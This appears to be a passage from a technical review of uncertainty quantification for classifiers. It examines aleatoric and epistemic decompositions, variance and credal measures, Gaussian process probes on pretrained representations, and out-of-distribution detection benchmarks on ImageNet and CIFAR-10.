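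They also claim, mistakenly, that mutual information can fall when the predictions spread out around the same average. Their example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions while keeping their average fixed lowers the average entropy and raises the mutual information. A measure that always rises with such a spread conflicts with the property about ignorance, which requires the measure to be highest for the uniform distribution, because moving all the weight from a uniform distribution equally to the two extremes is a spread with the same average.

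There is a stronger objection to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two have the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even for a label that really is ambiguous. Mutual information avoids this only by giving a low epistemic value at the start. In either case, the aleatoric estimate depends on what the model has learned as well as on the data.

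Wimmer and colleagues tested this by training on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets, with either ten networks or ten samples from a Laplace approximation. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell, although it should have approached its true value from below.

They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on near-squares and irregular polygons. The near-squares should have raised mainly the aleatoric part. This was roughly true with the ensemble, but the Laplace approximation put most of the extra uncertainty in the epistemic part. The polygons, which belonged to neither class, raised almost only the epistemic part with the Laplace approximation, but raised both parts with the ensemble. A high epistemic value on an OOD image may therefore depend as much on the method as on the image.

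### Variance-based, per-class and credal measures

Variance offers another way to split the uncertainty. For a two-class probe that gives "dog" the probability p_m,

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

The last term, the variance of the probes' outputs, is the epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends this to several classes by treating each class as its own yes-or-no question. Variance passes the test of equal shifts, since outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as outputs of 0.8 and 1.0.

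It has a drawback for rare classes. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, the variance can't exceed 0.0099, however strongly the predictors disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by dividing the variance of each class's probability by twice its average:

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2p̄_k)

The upper limit for the rare class is then 0.495. The C_k values sum to approximately the mutual information, so they show which classes the disagreement concerns. Toure and Stephens apply this to photographs of diabetic eye disease, where doubt between two mild grades matters much less than doubt between a mild grade and a severe one.

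The approximation works best when the predictors nearly agree. For predictions of 0.4 and 0.6, the C_k values add up to 0.020, matching the mutual information. For 0.99 and 0.01, treated as the whole distribution, they add up to 0.480, while the mutual information is 0.637. Toure and Stephens provide a warning signal based on how skewed the predictions are, but it is zero here because the two predictions are symmetrical.

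Credal measures do not assume that the predictors have known weights. A credal set contains every plausible prediction, such as all those between the lowest and highest probability that an ensemble gives each class. The highest entropy in the set is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. With two classes, the epistemic part is at its maximum under complete ignorance, because the set then includes both a probability of 0.5 and complete certainty.

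| Probabilities of "dog" | Mutual information | Variance | Credal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.240 | 0.637 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.083 | 0.693 |
| 99 probes at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.637 |
| 0.97 and 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credal difference handles ignorance well, but it is sensitive to outliers. In the sixth row, one stray probe among a hundred raises it as much as an even split does. An unlucky bootstrap sample could easily produce such a probe. Hofman and colleagues describe a version that can discard the most extreme members before forming the set, though they keep all of them in their tests.

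Other measures have no upper limit. Aldomà and colleagues mention the average divergence between pairs of predictors, which grows without bound as the predictors approach certainty in opposite answers. Valdenegro-Toro describes a split computed on logits, in which each network predicts a mean and a variance for every logit. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. In the example with logits of 1 and 2, the variance of the means is 0.25. It rises to 6.25 for logits of 5 and 10, where mutual information fell. Such a score could detect a distant sparrow that both probes confidently classify as a dog, if their logits differ.

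Changing the uncertainty measure can't help if the predictors give identical answers, as in the table's last row. Toure and Stephens found that how they approximated the distribution over predictors affected the results at least as much as the choice of measure. For a probe with 40 observations, replacing bootstrapping with a Laplace approximation or a Gaussian process may therefore matter more than replacing mutual information with variance.

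## Gaussian process probes and their detection experiment

Gaussian process probes replace a single linear probe with a distribution over linear probes that stays wide where there are no observations. Wang and colleagues designed them mainly to find out which concepts a pretrained model represents, and treated out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a second use. The method needs access only to the model's representations of the inputs, not to its training data, gradients or architecture.

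### A Beta prior and two Gaussian processes

For a given photograph, g is the probability that its label is positive, say "dog". Before any observations, g follows a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters. Wang and colleagues set both parameters to ε. If ε is 1, all values of g are equally plausible. A larger ε makes values near 0.5 more plausible, which suits a fuzzy concept, and a smaller ε makes values near 0 and 1 more plausible, which suits a concept with clear-cut labels.

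A positive label changes the distribution from Beta(ε, ε) to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s). The strength s sets how much one observation counts. The experiments use ε = 0.1 and s = 5, so one positive label moves the average of g from 0.5 to 5.1/5.2, or about 0.98.

This update applies only to the photograph that has the label. To carry the information over to similar photographs, the method rewrites the Beta distribution in terms of Gaussians:

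1. A Beta variable equals t_α/(t_α + t_β), where t_α and t_β are independent Gamma variables whose shape parameters are the two Beta parameters.
2. The method replaces each Gamma variable with a log-normal variable that has the same mean and variance, so that its logarithm is Gaussian. For a Beta parameter α, this Gaussian has variance log(1/α + 1), and its mean is log α minus half that variance.
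3. The two logarithms, f_α and f_β, become Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any set of representations are jointly Gaussian. Similar representations then have similar values.

The difference f = f_α − f_β is the log-odds of "dog" for a representation a, so

g(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(a)))

Dimitrios Milios and colleagues introduced this construction in 2018. It turns classification into regression, for which Gaussian processes have exact formulas, so fitting the probe requires no iterative training.

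The log-normal step is a rough approximation when ε is small. A true Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution puts about 64% of its weight within 0.01 of either 0 or 1, but the approximation puts only about 4% there. The approximation still has two peaks, near 0.01 and 0.99. Wang and colleagues suggest plotting both curves and adjusting the parameter until the approximation looks right.

### The cosine kernel as a distribution over linear probes

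A kernel k(a, a′) sets how strongly the function's values at two representations vary together. To match the Beta prior, the variance k(a, a) must be the same for every representation, namely v = log(1/ε + 1). This kernel meets the condition:

k(a, a′) = v (aᵀa′ + 1) / √((‖a‖² + 1)(‖a′‖² + 1))

The paper prints ‖a‖ where ‖a‖² belongs, and the formula as printed does not give k(a, a) = v. The fraction multiplying v, called c here, is the cosine of the angle between the two representations after an entry equal to 1 is appended to each.

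Using this kernel is equivalent to drawing random linear probes. If ψ(a) is the vector (a, 1) rescaled to length √v, then f(a) = wᵀψ(a), where the weights w are Gaussian and the extra entry supplies the intercept. Each draw of w has the same flat decision boundary as an ordinary linear probe, because rescaling (a, 1) changes the size of the logit but not its sign. After conditioning on the observations, w is still Gaussian, with a new mean and covariance, so an experimenter can sample as many plausible probes as needed.

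The rescaling fixes a problem with ordinary linear probes, whose logits grow without limit as an input moves away from the origin. But it also makes the method nearly insensitive to the length of a representation. If an observation has length 10, a query of length 20 in the same direction has c = 0.999, so it counts as almost identical. A query with a representation close to zero, as a plain black image might have, has c = 0.10 and counts as unfamiliar. This is an advantage over Mahalanobis distance, which often fails to flag such images, but it depends on ordinary representations being much longer than 1.

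### The posterior variance after one observation

For f_α, the method treats a positive label as a noisy measurement of log t_α with noise variance v′ = log(1/(ε + s) + 1), and a negative label as a measurement with the much larger noise variance v. For f_β, the two noise variances swap. Let A stand for all the observed representations, K for their kernel matrix, and K_α and K_β for K with the appropriate noise variances added along the diagonal. The variance of f at a query a is then

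k_D(a, a) = 2v − k(a, A)(K_α⁻¹ + K_β⁻¹)k(A, a)

With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, v is log 11 = 2.398 and v′ is log(1 + 1/5.1) = 0.179. After a single positive observation, the two parts are

variance of f_α = v − c²v²/(v + v′) = 2.398 − 2.231c²

variance of f_β = v − c²v/2 = 2.398 − 1.199c²

These add up to 4.80 − 3.43c². A query orthogonal to the observation (c = 0) keeps the full prior variance of 4.80. As c increases, the variance falls slowly at first, to 3.94 at c = 0.5, then faster, to 2.02 at c = 0.9 and 0.17 + 1.20 = 1.37 for an identical query (c = 1). The mean of f is 4.69c, so the identical query gets a probability of "dog" of about 0.98.

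A positive label leaves the second Beta parameter at ε, so it should provide no new information about f_β. Oddly, the method still enters the unchanged value as a measurement, which halves the variance of f_β. Under the log-normal approximation to Beta(5.1, 0.1), the log-odds would have a variance of 0.18 + 2.40 = 2.58, so the Gaussian process has a noticeably lower variance than the distribution it is meant to approximate.

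### Judged probability, alea and episteme

Wang and colleagues compute three quantities from the distribution of g(a), with terms adapted from work on human judgement by the psychologists Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen:

- **Judged probability** is the average of g(a), the single number that an ordinary probe would report.
- **Alea** is the average entropy of the label, E[−g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)]. It matches the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition, with the Gaussian process in place of an ensemble.
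- **Episteme** is minus the entropy of the distribution of g(a) itself. High episteme means that the observations have narrowed g(a) down to a small range.

Episteme therefore measures knowledge, unlike the epistemic uncertainty in the previous section, which measures ignorance. Episteme has a minimum of 0, reached when all probabilities are equally plausible, and no upper limit. Wimmer and colleagues criticized mutual information partly because it indicates only modest epistemic uncertainty in that state of complete ignorance.

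The motivating example is an olive. In a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit. They know plenty about olives and fruit, but the concept has a fuzzy edge. Now suppose someone sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket", an invented word. They may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but only because one example doesn't settle what the word means. Gaussian process probes gave these results:

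| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The result for "fruit" is close to the human figure. Episteme is much lower for "blicket", as it should be. The judged probability of 91% is less convincing, because Wang and colleagues argue that a rational judge with little knowledge should stay near 50%.

Another demonstration used CoCa, a network pretrained on images and captions, and added observations one at a time. With one labelled rabbit as the only positive example, the judged probability for a query photograph of a rabbit was 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example reduced it to 0.6, since dogs and rabbits are fairly close in CoCa's representation. Adding a second rabbit as a positive example raised both the judged probability and the episteme. Labelling the second rabbit negative instead reduced the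 judged probability to 0.37.

### Why the detector uses the latent variance

The detector uses the variance of f, called the latent variance, as its score, S(x) = k_D(φ(x), φ(x)). It does not use episteme, although low episteme might seem a natural sign of an unfamiliar input. Google Research also recommends the latent variance for OOD detection in its instructions for the code.

One reason is that the latent variance is faster to compute, since it comes directly from the formula above, while episteme also requires an average over the distribution of f. The entropy of g cannot exceed the entropy of f, which depends only on the latent variance. A low variance therefore guarantees some episteme, but a high variance does not guarantee low episteme.

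The other reason is that episteme depends heavily on the prior. A prior that favors clear-cut labels concentrates g near 0 and 1, which raises episteme under the entropy formula even before the probe has any observations. Wang and colleagues found the latent variance more robust to the choice of prior.

The one-observation example can be extended to show a further problem with episteme:

| Query | Judged probability | Alea | Episteme | Latent variance |
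|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to every observation | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 4.80 |
| Identical to one positive observation | 0.98 | 0.08 | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| Identical to one positive and one negative observation | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The third query is familiar because two observations lie at the same point, but its label is ambiguous. Its episteme is far closer to the orthogonal query's than to the second query's. A detector that used episteme might therefore flag half-hidden dogs as well as sparrows. The latent variance correctly groups the ambiguous query with the familiar ones.

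However, the latent variance depends partly on the labels. Two positive observations at the same point reduce it to 0.89, while one positive and one negative reduce it to 0.31, because f_α and f_β each become precise only with an observation of their own label. In ordinary Gaussian process regression with constant noise, the labels don't affect the variance. Here, an animal whose representation falls among both dogs and cats can look more familiar than one whose representation falls among dogs alone.

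### How it differs from Mahalanobis distance

Wang and colleagues point out that the latent variance looks very similar to Mahalanobis distance, and say that the difference is that one compares the values of functions while the other compares activations. With the cosine kernel this distinction is thin, because the functions are linear in the rescaled activations. The same variance can be written in terms of the representations themselves. For f_α, it is

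ψ(a)ᵀ (I + Σ_i ψ(a_i)ψ(a_i)ᵀ/σ_i²)⁻¹ ψ(a)

where σ_i² is the noise variance of observation i. This is a regularised Mahalanobis distance with three changes. It measures from the origin instead of from a class mean, it rescales every representation to the same length first (much as *Mahalanobis++* does), and the prior sets the amount of regularisation.

The last change matters most when there are so few observations that the plain Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero. Here, the identity matrix I keeps the variance finite in every direction. If 30% of a query's squared length lies in directions that no observation covers, those directions add 0.3 × 4.80 = 1.44 to its score. A new dog will usually have some of its squared length in those directions too, but its score rises only in proportion to that share.

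The drawback is that the score has a maximum, as mutual information does. No query can score above 4.80, so a sparrow and a page of text could both score close to it.

### Validation with flipped labels

Testing whether a probe measures ambiguity requires data whose true ambiguity is known. Wang and colleagues used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of a single object in a room. The images vary in the colour of the floor, wall and object, and in the object's size, shape and orientation. The researchers grouped the colours into warm and cool, and the sizes into small and large.

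They first checked that the method works as an ordinary probe. They trained one network to recognise all 64 combinations of these colours, sizes and shapes, another to recognise only shape and size, and a third to recognise only colour. Gaussian process probes classified about as well as ordinary linear probes, and needed as few as 10 observations for the colour concepts. The network trained on shape and size also represented colour well, without being trained to. In these images, only colour separates an object from its background, so a network has to detect colour to find the shape.

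For the ambiguity test, the researchers used the first network and the colour concepts, and randomly changed some positive labels in the observations to negative. They kept each positive label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a good probe should assign that probability to images that were originally positive.

The main comparison was between Gaussian process probes and ensembles of 100 bootstrapped linear probes. The Gaussian process probes' judged probabilities correlated much better with the true probabilities at every number of observations.

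When half of the positive labels had been flipped, about half of the ensembles' predictions for these images were above 0.8 and the other half below 0.2, so the average was about right but hardly any individual prediction was. Their alea was also low, although the true value is 0.69. When there are more dimensions than observations, linear probes can usually fit every label exactly, including the flipped ones, so each query probably got whichever label its nearest observations happened to have. The alea of Gaussian process probes rose towards 0.69 as observations were added, and fell towards 0 when no labels had been flipped.

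The ensembles had higher episteme with only two observations than with more. This can happen when both observations have the same label. Every bootstrap sample then contains only that label, so all 100 probes agree and the ensemble's episteme is misleadingly high.

When only a quarter of the positive labels were kept, Gaussian process probes still ranked positive images above negative ones almost perfectly, with a classification AUROC near 1. Their accuracy was only about 0.5 because they correctly gave most positive images a probability below 0.5. The ensembles had higher accuracy here, which shows that accuracy can be misleading for a fuzzy concept.

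This is good evidence that Gaussian process probes measure label ambiguity better than these ensembles. A stronger penalty on the ensembles' weights would have made their predictions less extreme, so some of the gap may come from their settings. The evidence about epistemic uncertainty is weaker because there is no true value to compare it with, so the test mostly checks whether episteme rises as observations are added. Comparable behaviour is guaranteed for the latent variance. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding observations can never increase a Gaussian process's variance if its other settings stay fixed. A detection experiment is needed to test whether the variance is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

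### The detection experiment

| | 3D Shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | The network trained on all 64 combinations | ResNet-50 and CoCa-Base, each tested separately |
| Probe's concepts | Warm or cool colours | Ten pairs of animal groups |
| ID queries | 1,024 images | 128 images from the two observed groups |
| OOD queries | 1,024 images of uniform random noise | 128 images of uniform random noise |

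The ten ImageNet tasks were dog versus snake, fish versus lizard, bird versus snake, dog versus bird, cat versus bird, fish versus snake, bird versus fish, snake versus lizard, cat versus dog, and bird versus lizard. Each animal group covers many ImageNet classes. For example, "dog" includes Chihuahuas and Maltese. The researchers took the observations and the ID queries from ImageNet's validation images and used no image as both. They made each OOD image by choosing every pixel at random, then passed it through the same backbone as the other images.

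They compared the latent variance with four baselines:

- the top probability of a linear probe
- Mahalanobis distance
- nearest neighbours
- the variance of the predictions of 100 bootstrapped linear probes

Wang and colleagues measured AUROC while increasing the number of observations. The latent variance performed about as well as the best baseline in each task, though it was not always the best score. Mahalanobis distance did worse, and they suggest this is because there were fewer observations than dimensions.

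A single score that performs about as well as the best baseline is useful, since a user can't know in advance which baseline that will be. But "on par" is imprecise. With 128 ID and 128 OOD images and an AUROC around 0.9, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about 0.02. Small differences between methods on any one ImageNet task therefore mean little, though comparing the methods on the same images and averaging over ten tasks reduces the noise.

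The bigger weakness is the OOD data. Random noise has no edges, objects or smooth surfaces, and it differs from a photograph in almost every statistic a network could pick up. The latent variance could have failed on noise and didn't, so the experiment shows that the score works in an easy case. But it gives very little evidence about whether the score would reject a sparrow, which shares fur-like texture, eyes and a natural background with the observed dogs and cats. Every task also used the same kind of noise, so changing the task from dog versus snake to cat versus bird changed only the familiar classes, and the ten tasks are less varied than they look.

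### A harder test from the same images

The ten tasks use only six animal groups: dogs, cats, birds, fish, snakes and lizards. Each task uses two of them, so the other four are out-of-distribution for its probe. For the dog-versus-cat probe, images of birds, fish, snakes or lizards could replace the noise. Across the ten tasks, this would give 40 combinations of a probe and an out-of-distribution group, without new data or changes to the probes.

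These combinations would also vary in difficulty. For a fish-versus-snake probe, lizards should be harder to detect as OOD than dogs because they look more like snakes. The same lizards would be ID for a snake-versus-lizard probe. A score that measures how familiar an input is to the probe should therefore classify them as OOD for the first probe and ID for the second, even though their representations are the same. Noise can't be used for this check because it is never ID.

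The test would also need to check for false alarms, since a detector that flags every animal not nearly identical to an observation would catch all the birds but also reject most new dogs. The observations could come from half of the dog breeds, with the other half used as extra ID queries. These unseen breeds still belong to the concept "dog", so the share that the detector rejects would show how narrowly it generalizes from the observations.

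ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's labels, so its training pushed birds and dogs apart, and even a simple distance measure might separate them well. Good detection with this backbone would therefore show that the probe can use a distinction the backbone has already learned. Repeating the test with a backbone pretrained without labels would show how much the result depends on training with labels.

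Bird images might also change the ranking of the methods. The latent variance is highest for representations that point in new directions, which noise may well produce. A bird's representation may consist mostly of features that dogs and cats also have, in unusual proportions. Part of it will probably still lie outside the directions covered by the observations, but the same is true of every new dog's representation. The formula isn't enough to determine how much the two distributions overlap.

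### Later work

No published study appears to have repeated the detection experiment with natural images of unfamiliar classes or built directly on Gaussian process probes, but there are related methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2024) proposes a detector that needs no OOD examples for training or tuning. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds an evidential probe to a pretrained network for graph data. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses Bayesian linear models of a language model's hidden states to predict whether its answers are correct.

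*GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) comes closest to the harder test. It fits Gaussian processes to frozen CLIP representations, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID and up to 16 labelled images per class. Each class has one Gaussian process for images, whose target value is 1 for every example, and another that uses text descriptions of the class. An ID image should be close to the examples of one class and far from those of most others, so its variance should differ widely between classes. For an OOD image, the variance should be high for every class. The method therefore multiplies the top probability by a factor that grows with the gap between the highest and lowest variance. Saito and colleagues found that this gap separated ID from OOD images better than the variance for the predicted class alone.

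With 16 images per class, the method had an average AUROC of 0.921 on four sets of natural OOD images, compared with 0.908 for a standard CLIP score that uses no labelled images. It did best on iNaturalist's plants (0.968) and worst on Textures (0.894). The Textures score may be too low, since *In or Out?* found ID objects in about a quarter of the Textures images it checked.

The variance accounted for only part of the gain, and it raised the method's AUROC only modestly when used without learned text prompts. The method was no better than the standard CLIP score with one, two or four images per class, and was consistently better only with eight. Gaussian processes can thus help to detect natural OOD images on a frozen backbone, but very small sets of observations may not be enough. This is only indirect evidence about the earlier Gaussian process probes, because the two methods differ in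 their kernel, score and use of text.

Bergna and colleagues include a baseline labelled "GPP", which is probably Gaussian process probes, although they never spell out the abbreviation. They trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, as the OOD data, then swapped the two datasets. Their table gives AUROCs for two scores, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information.

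| Method | Digits as ID, entropy | Digits as ID, mutual information | Clothing as ID, entropy | Clothing as ID, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| Linear probing | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| "GPP" | 0.934 | 0.904 | 0.867 | 0.962 |
| Bergna and colleagues' faster version | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.993 |

If the baseline is what it seems to be, Gaussian process probes clearly beat linear probing here, by a wide margin on clothing. They did worse than the new method, which places Gaussian processes on activations inside the network. But neither score in the table is the latent variance, so even this comparison doesn't test the detector that Wang and colleagues recommend.

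The baseline was also severely underconfident. It classified 97.8% of the digits correctly, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.784, so its average confidence must have been only about 0.19. Wang and colleagues developed the method for two labels, and the underconfidence may come from how the baseline handled ten.

It was also slow, taking about 23,500 seconds on the digit test set, compared with about 2 seconds for the new method. On the clothing test set, which has the same number of images, it took about a tenth as long, for no obvious reason. An exact Gaussian process has to work with a matrix that has a row and a column for every observation. This takes almost no time with 40 observations, but is very slow with the tens of thousands of images in MNIST's training set.

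## Whether epistemic estimates detect unfamiliar inputs in benchmarks

Bergna and colleagues judged an epistemic estimate by whether it was higher for images of clothing than for images of digits. Comparing estimates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs is now the usual way to test them, mainly because the true epistemic uncertainty is not known.

### Why detection stands in for a ground truth

Researchers can check aleatoric estimates against disagreement among human annotators. ImageNet-ReaL, for example, contains several annotators' labels for each ImageNet validation image, and an image on which they disagree is probably ambiguous.

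Mucsányi and colleagues define the true epistemic uncertainty for an input as how much the prediction would vary if someone trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh training set from the same source. This would take far too much computation for ImageNet networks, so they have no reference value to compare estimates with and test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead. The intuition behind this test, according to Hofman and colleagues, is that epistemic uncertainty should reflect a lack of knowledge, and an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the typical case.

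Using OOD detection to test epistemic estimates assumes that a model has higher epistemic uncertainty on OOD inputs than on in-distribution (ID) ones, which is often false. Suppose one in five ID photographs for the dog-versus-cat probe shows an unusual breed, on which the probe's epistemic uncertainty is as high as it is on birds. A perfect epistemic estimate would then have an AUROC of only 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9 on birds. A perfect estimate would also miss a wolf, which is OOD but has low epistemic uncertainty because nearly every probe fitted to dogs and cats will classify it as a dog, so the prediction would hardly vary. Meanwhile, a score unrelated to epistemic uncertainty can do well if it reacts to any other difference between the two sets of images.

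### Nineteen methods on corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods. Twelve produce a second-order distribution, and the other seven, including a plain classifier as the baseline, produce a score directly. For ImageNet, the researchers trained each method for 50 epochs from a pretrained ResNet-50 and averaged the results over five runs. DUQ had memory and stability problems at that scale, so only 18 methods have ImageNet results. All 19 ran on CIFAR-10 with a different network.

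The detection test used half clean ImageNet photographs and half corrupted images from ImageNet-C, at severity two out of five. Corruption at this level lowers the classifier's accuracy by 27%. Whether corrupted images should count as OOD is disputed.

Mahalanobis distance ranked first, but it had the advantage of being the only method that learned from OOD examples. This version combines distances from several layers, and it learned the layer weights from a validation set of clean images and severity-two corruptions. At severity three, the deep ensemble and the shallow ensemble, which has several output heads on one backbone, overtook it. At severities four and five, it did worse than the plain classifier, even though the images were further from the training data and every other method detected them more easily.

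DDU, which also measures density in the representation, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. Unlike the Mahalanobis method, it uses only the last layer before the logits, is fitted without corrupted images, and estimates a separate covariance for each class. The separate covariances may matter a lot here because ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's representation.

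The twelve second-order methods had their own advantage, because the researchers tried up to fourteen ways of turning a second-order distribution into a score and reported the best. The best score was often not the epistemic part. With a Gaussian process output layer, for example, the aleatoric part detected corrupted images clearly better than the epistemic part. The same was true of almost every method when the researchers compared the two parts of the entropy decomposition directly.

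Blurring a picture of a dog may make every network in an ensemble less confident in the same way. If each network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is 0.611 and the epistemic part is 0. The aleatoric part is useful for detecting the blur, but the epistemic part misses it because it measures uncertainty about which predictor is right, and the networks' predictions are identical.

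### Two estimates that rise and fall together

The same study tested whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the decomposition measure different things. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two estimates put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve second-order methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Adding corrupted images to create more epistemic uncertainty lowered the ImageNet correlations only slightly. An alternative decomposition, based on Bregman divergences, gave similar results.

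Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the parts are so similar because both come from the same set of logits. A two-network example shows how this can happen. Suppose the networks' logits for "dog" always differ by 1:

| Logits | Probabilities of "dog" | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.982 and 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.378 and 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.030 |

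The disagreement in logits is the same in both rows, but the epistemic and aleatoric parts are both much larger in the second. Probabilities near 1 can differ only slightly, so the epistemic part tends to be small wherever the aleatoric part is small.

Some of the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates may be real, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and a network has had less chance to learn about them. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable for this reason, the researchers compared the methods' epistemic estimates with the annotators' disagreement instead of with the methods' own aleatoric estimates. The highest correlation was 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, well below the correlations between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates.

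That comparison somewhat favors their argument, because the unavoidable correlation could be higher than 0.45. A handful of annotators gives a noisy measure of ambiguity, and they all agree on many images, which produces ties. Noise and ties both tend to lower a rank correlation. Toure and Stephens also cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must correlate to some degree. A correlation of 0.99 still looks hard to defend, because one estimate then adds almost no information to the other.

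Almost every method's score had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the annotators' disagreement, but the Mahalanobis score had almost none. Combining the Mahalanobis score with the plain classifier's uncertainty was useful because the correlation between them was only 0.15.

Low correlation between the estimates isn't enough, since a random number is uncorrelated with everything. Mucsányi and colleagues also require each estimate to perform its own task well. The Mahalanobis score meets that requirement at severity two, where its layer weights came from, but not at severity four. DDU similarly pairs a density with a classifier's entropy, but it uses no OOD examples, and its density was the worst detector of all. Taking the two estimates from different parts of the network still seems promising, but this experiment doesn't show that it works for an unanticipated shift.

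### New classes instead of corruptions

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published a comparison of 23 methods that used images of new classes as the OOD data. With ImageNet as ID, they used SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data and the iNaturalist plants and Textures as far-OOD data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and scored each method with the epistemic measure that its original paper proposed. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

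| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Plain classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ten heads on one backbone | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.644 | 0.678 |
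| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The best and worst performers both include credal and second-order methods, so the type of representation alone doesn't determine how well a method does. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble and differs only in its score, which is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set instead of the mutual information. This change raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800.

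Temperature scaling is the most awkward result for the idea that detection measures epistemic uncertainty. It takes one trained classifier and divides all its logits by a constant, chosen to make the probabilities more accurate on held-out data. Hofman and colleagues themselves say that such calibration methods can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Yet it did slightly better than ten networks on near-OOD data. (It can't help a two-class probe, because dividing a single logit by a constant leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.)

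The gains from the best methods are also modest for the training time they require. Training an ensemble on ImageNet took about 25 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a single model. In the earlier tests by Krumpl and colleagues, relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.808 on the same two near-OOD datasets with a single ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared their networks differently, but it gives no reason to expect an ensemble to beat a good distance score.

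The most relevant method for probing is ten linear heads on a shared backbone. It did worse than a plain classifier on ImageNet and was at chance on CIFAR-10, with 0.502 on near-OOD data and 0.498 on far-OOD data. Mucsányi and colleagues found that a shallow ensemble was the best of the second-order methods at detecting corrupted images, but that was with its best-performing score. When they used its epistemic part instead, it fell to the level of the plain classifier. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's heads agreed so closely that the average epistemic part rounded to zero. Bootstrapped probes with 40 observations should disagree more than heads trained on a full dataset, but probes that share a backbone can't be assumed to disagree.

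DDU's results depend heavily on the data. On near-OOD images, it did worse than the plain classifier when ImageNet was the in-distribution dataset, but better when CIFAR-10 was (0.899 against 0.872). On CIFAR-10, the network's representation has 512 dimensions and each class has several thousand training images, which is plenty to estimate a separate covariance for each class. This fits the explanation that DDU did poorly on ImageNet because there were too few images per class.

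The evidential methods also did much better on CIFAR-10, though still worse than the plain classifier. The Posterior Network was nearly at chance on ImageNet but reached 0.837 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data. It may fail on ImageNet because it has to estimate a density for each of a thousand classes in a space with only 16 dimensions. A later variant, the Natural Posterior Network, scored 0.256 on the same CIFAR-10 data, so it was usually less uncertain about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar one.

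### The choice of measure

Hofman and colleagues then kept the trained models fixed and changed only the uncertainty formula. One alternative replaces entropy with squared distances, which makes the epistemic part the variance of the predictions, summed over the classes. The other uses the zero-one loss, and its epistemic part is zero whenever all the predictors have the same top class.

Entropy gave the highest AUROC for almost every method and dataset. For a deep ensemble on NINCO, it reached 0.849, compared with 0.787 for variance and 0.780 for the zero-one version. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the iNaturalist plants, SNGP scored higher than the ten-headed network with entropy (0.781 to 0.651) but lower with variance (0.567 to 0.608). A claim that one method represents epistemic uncertainty better than another therefore has to specify the measure.

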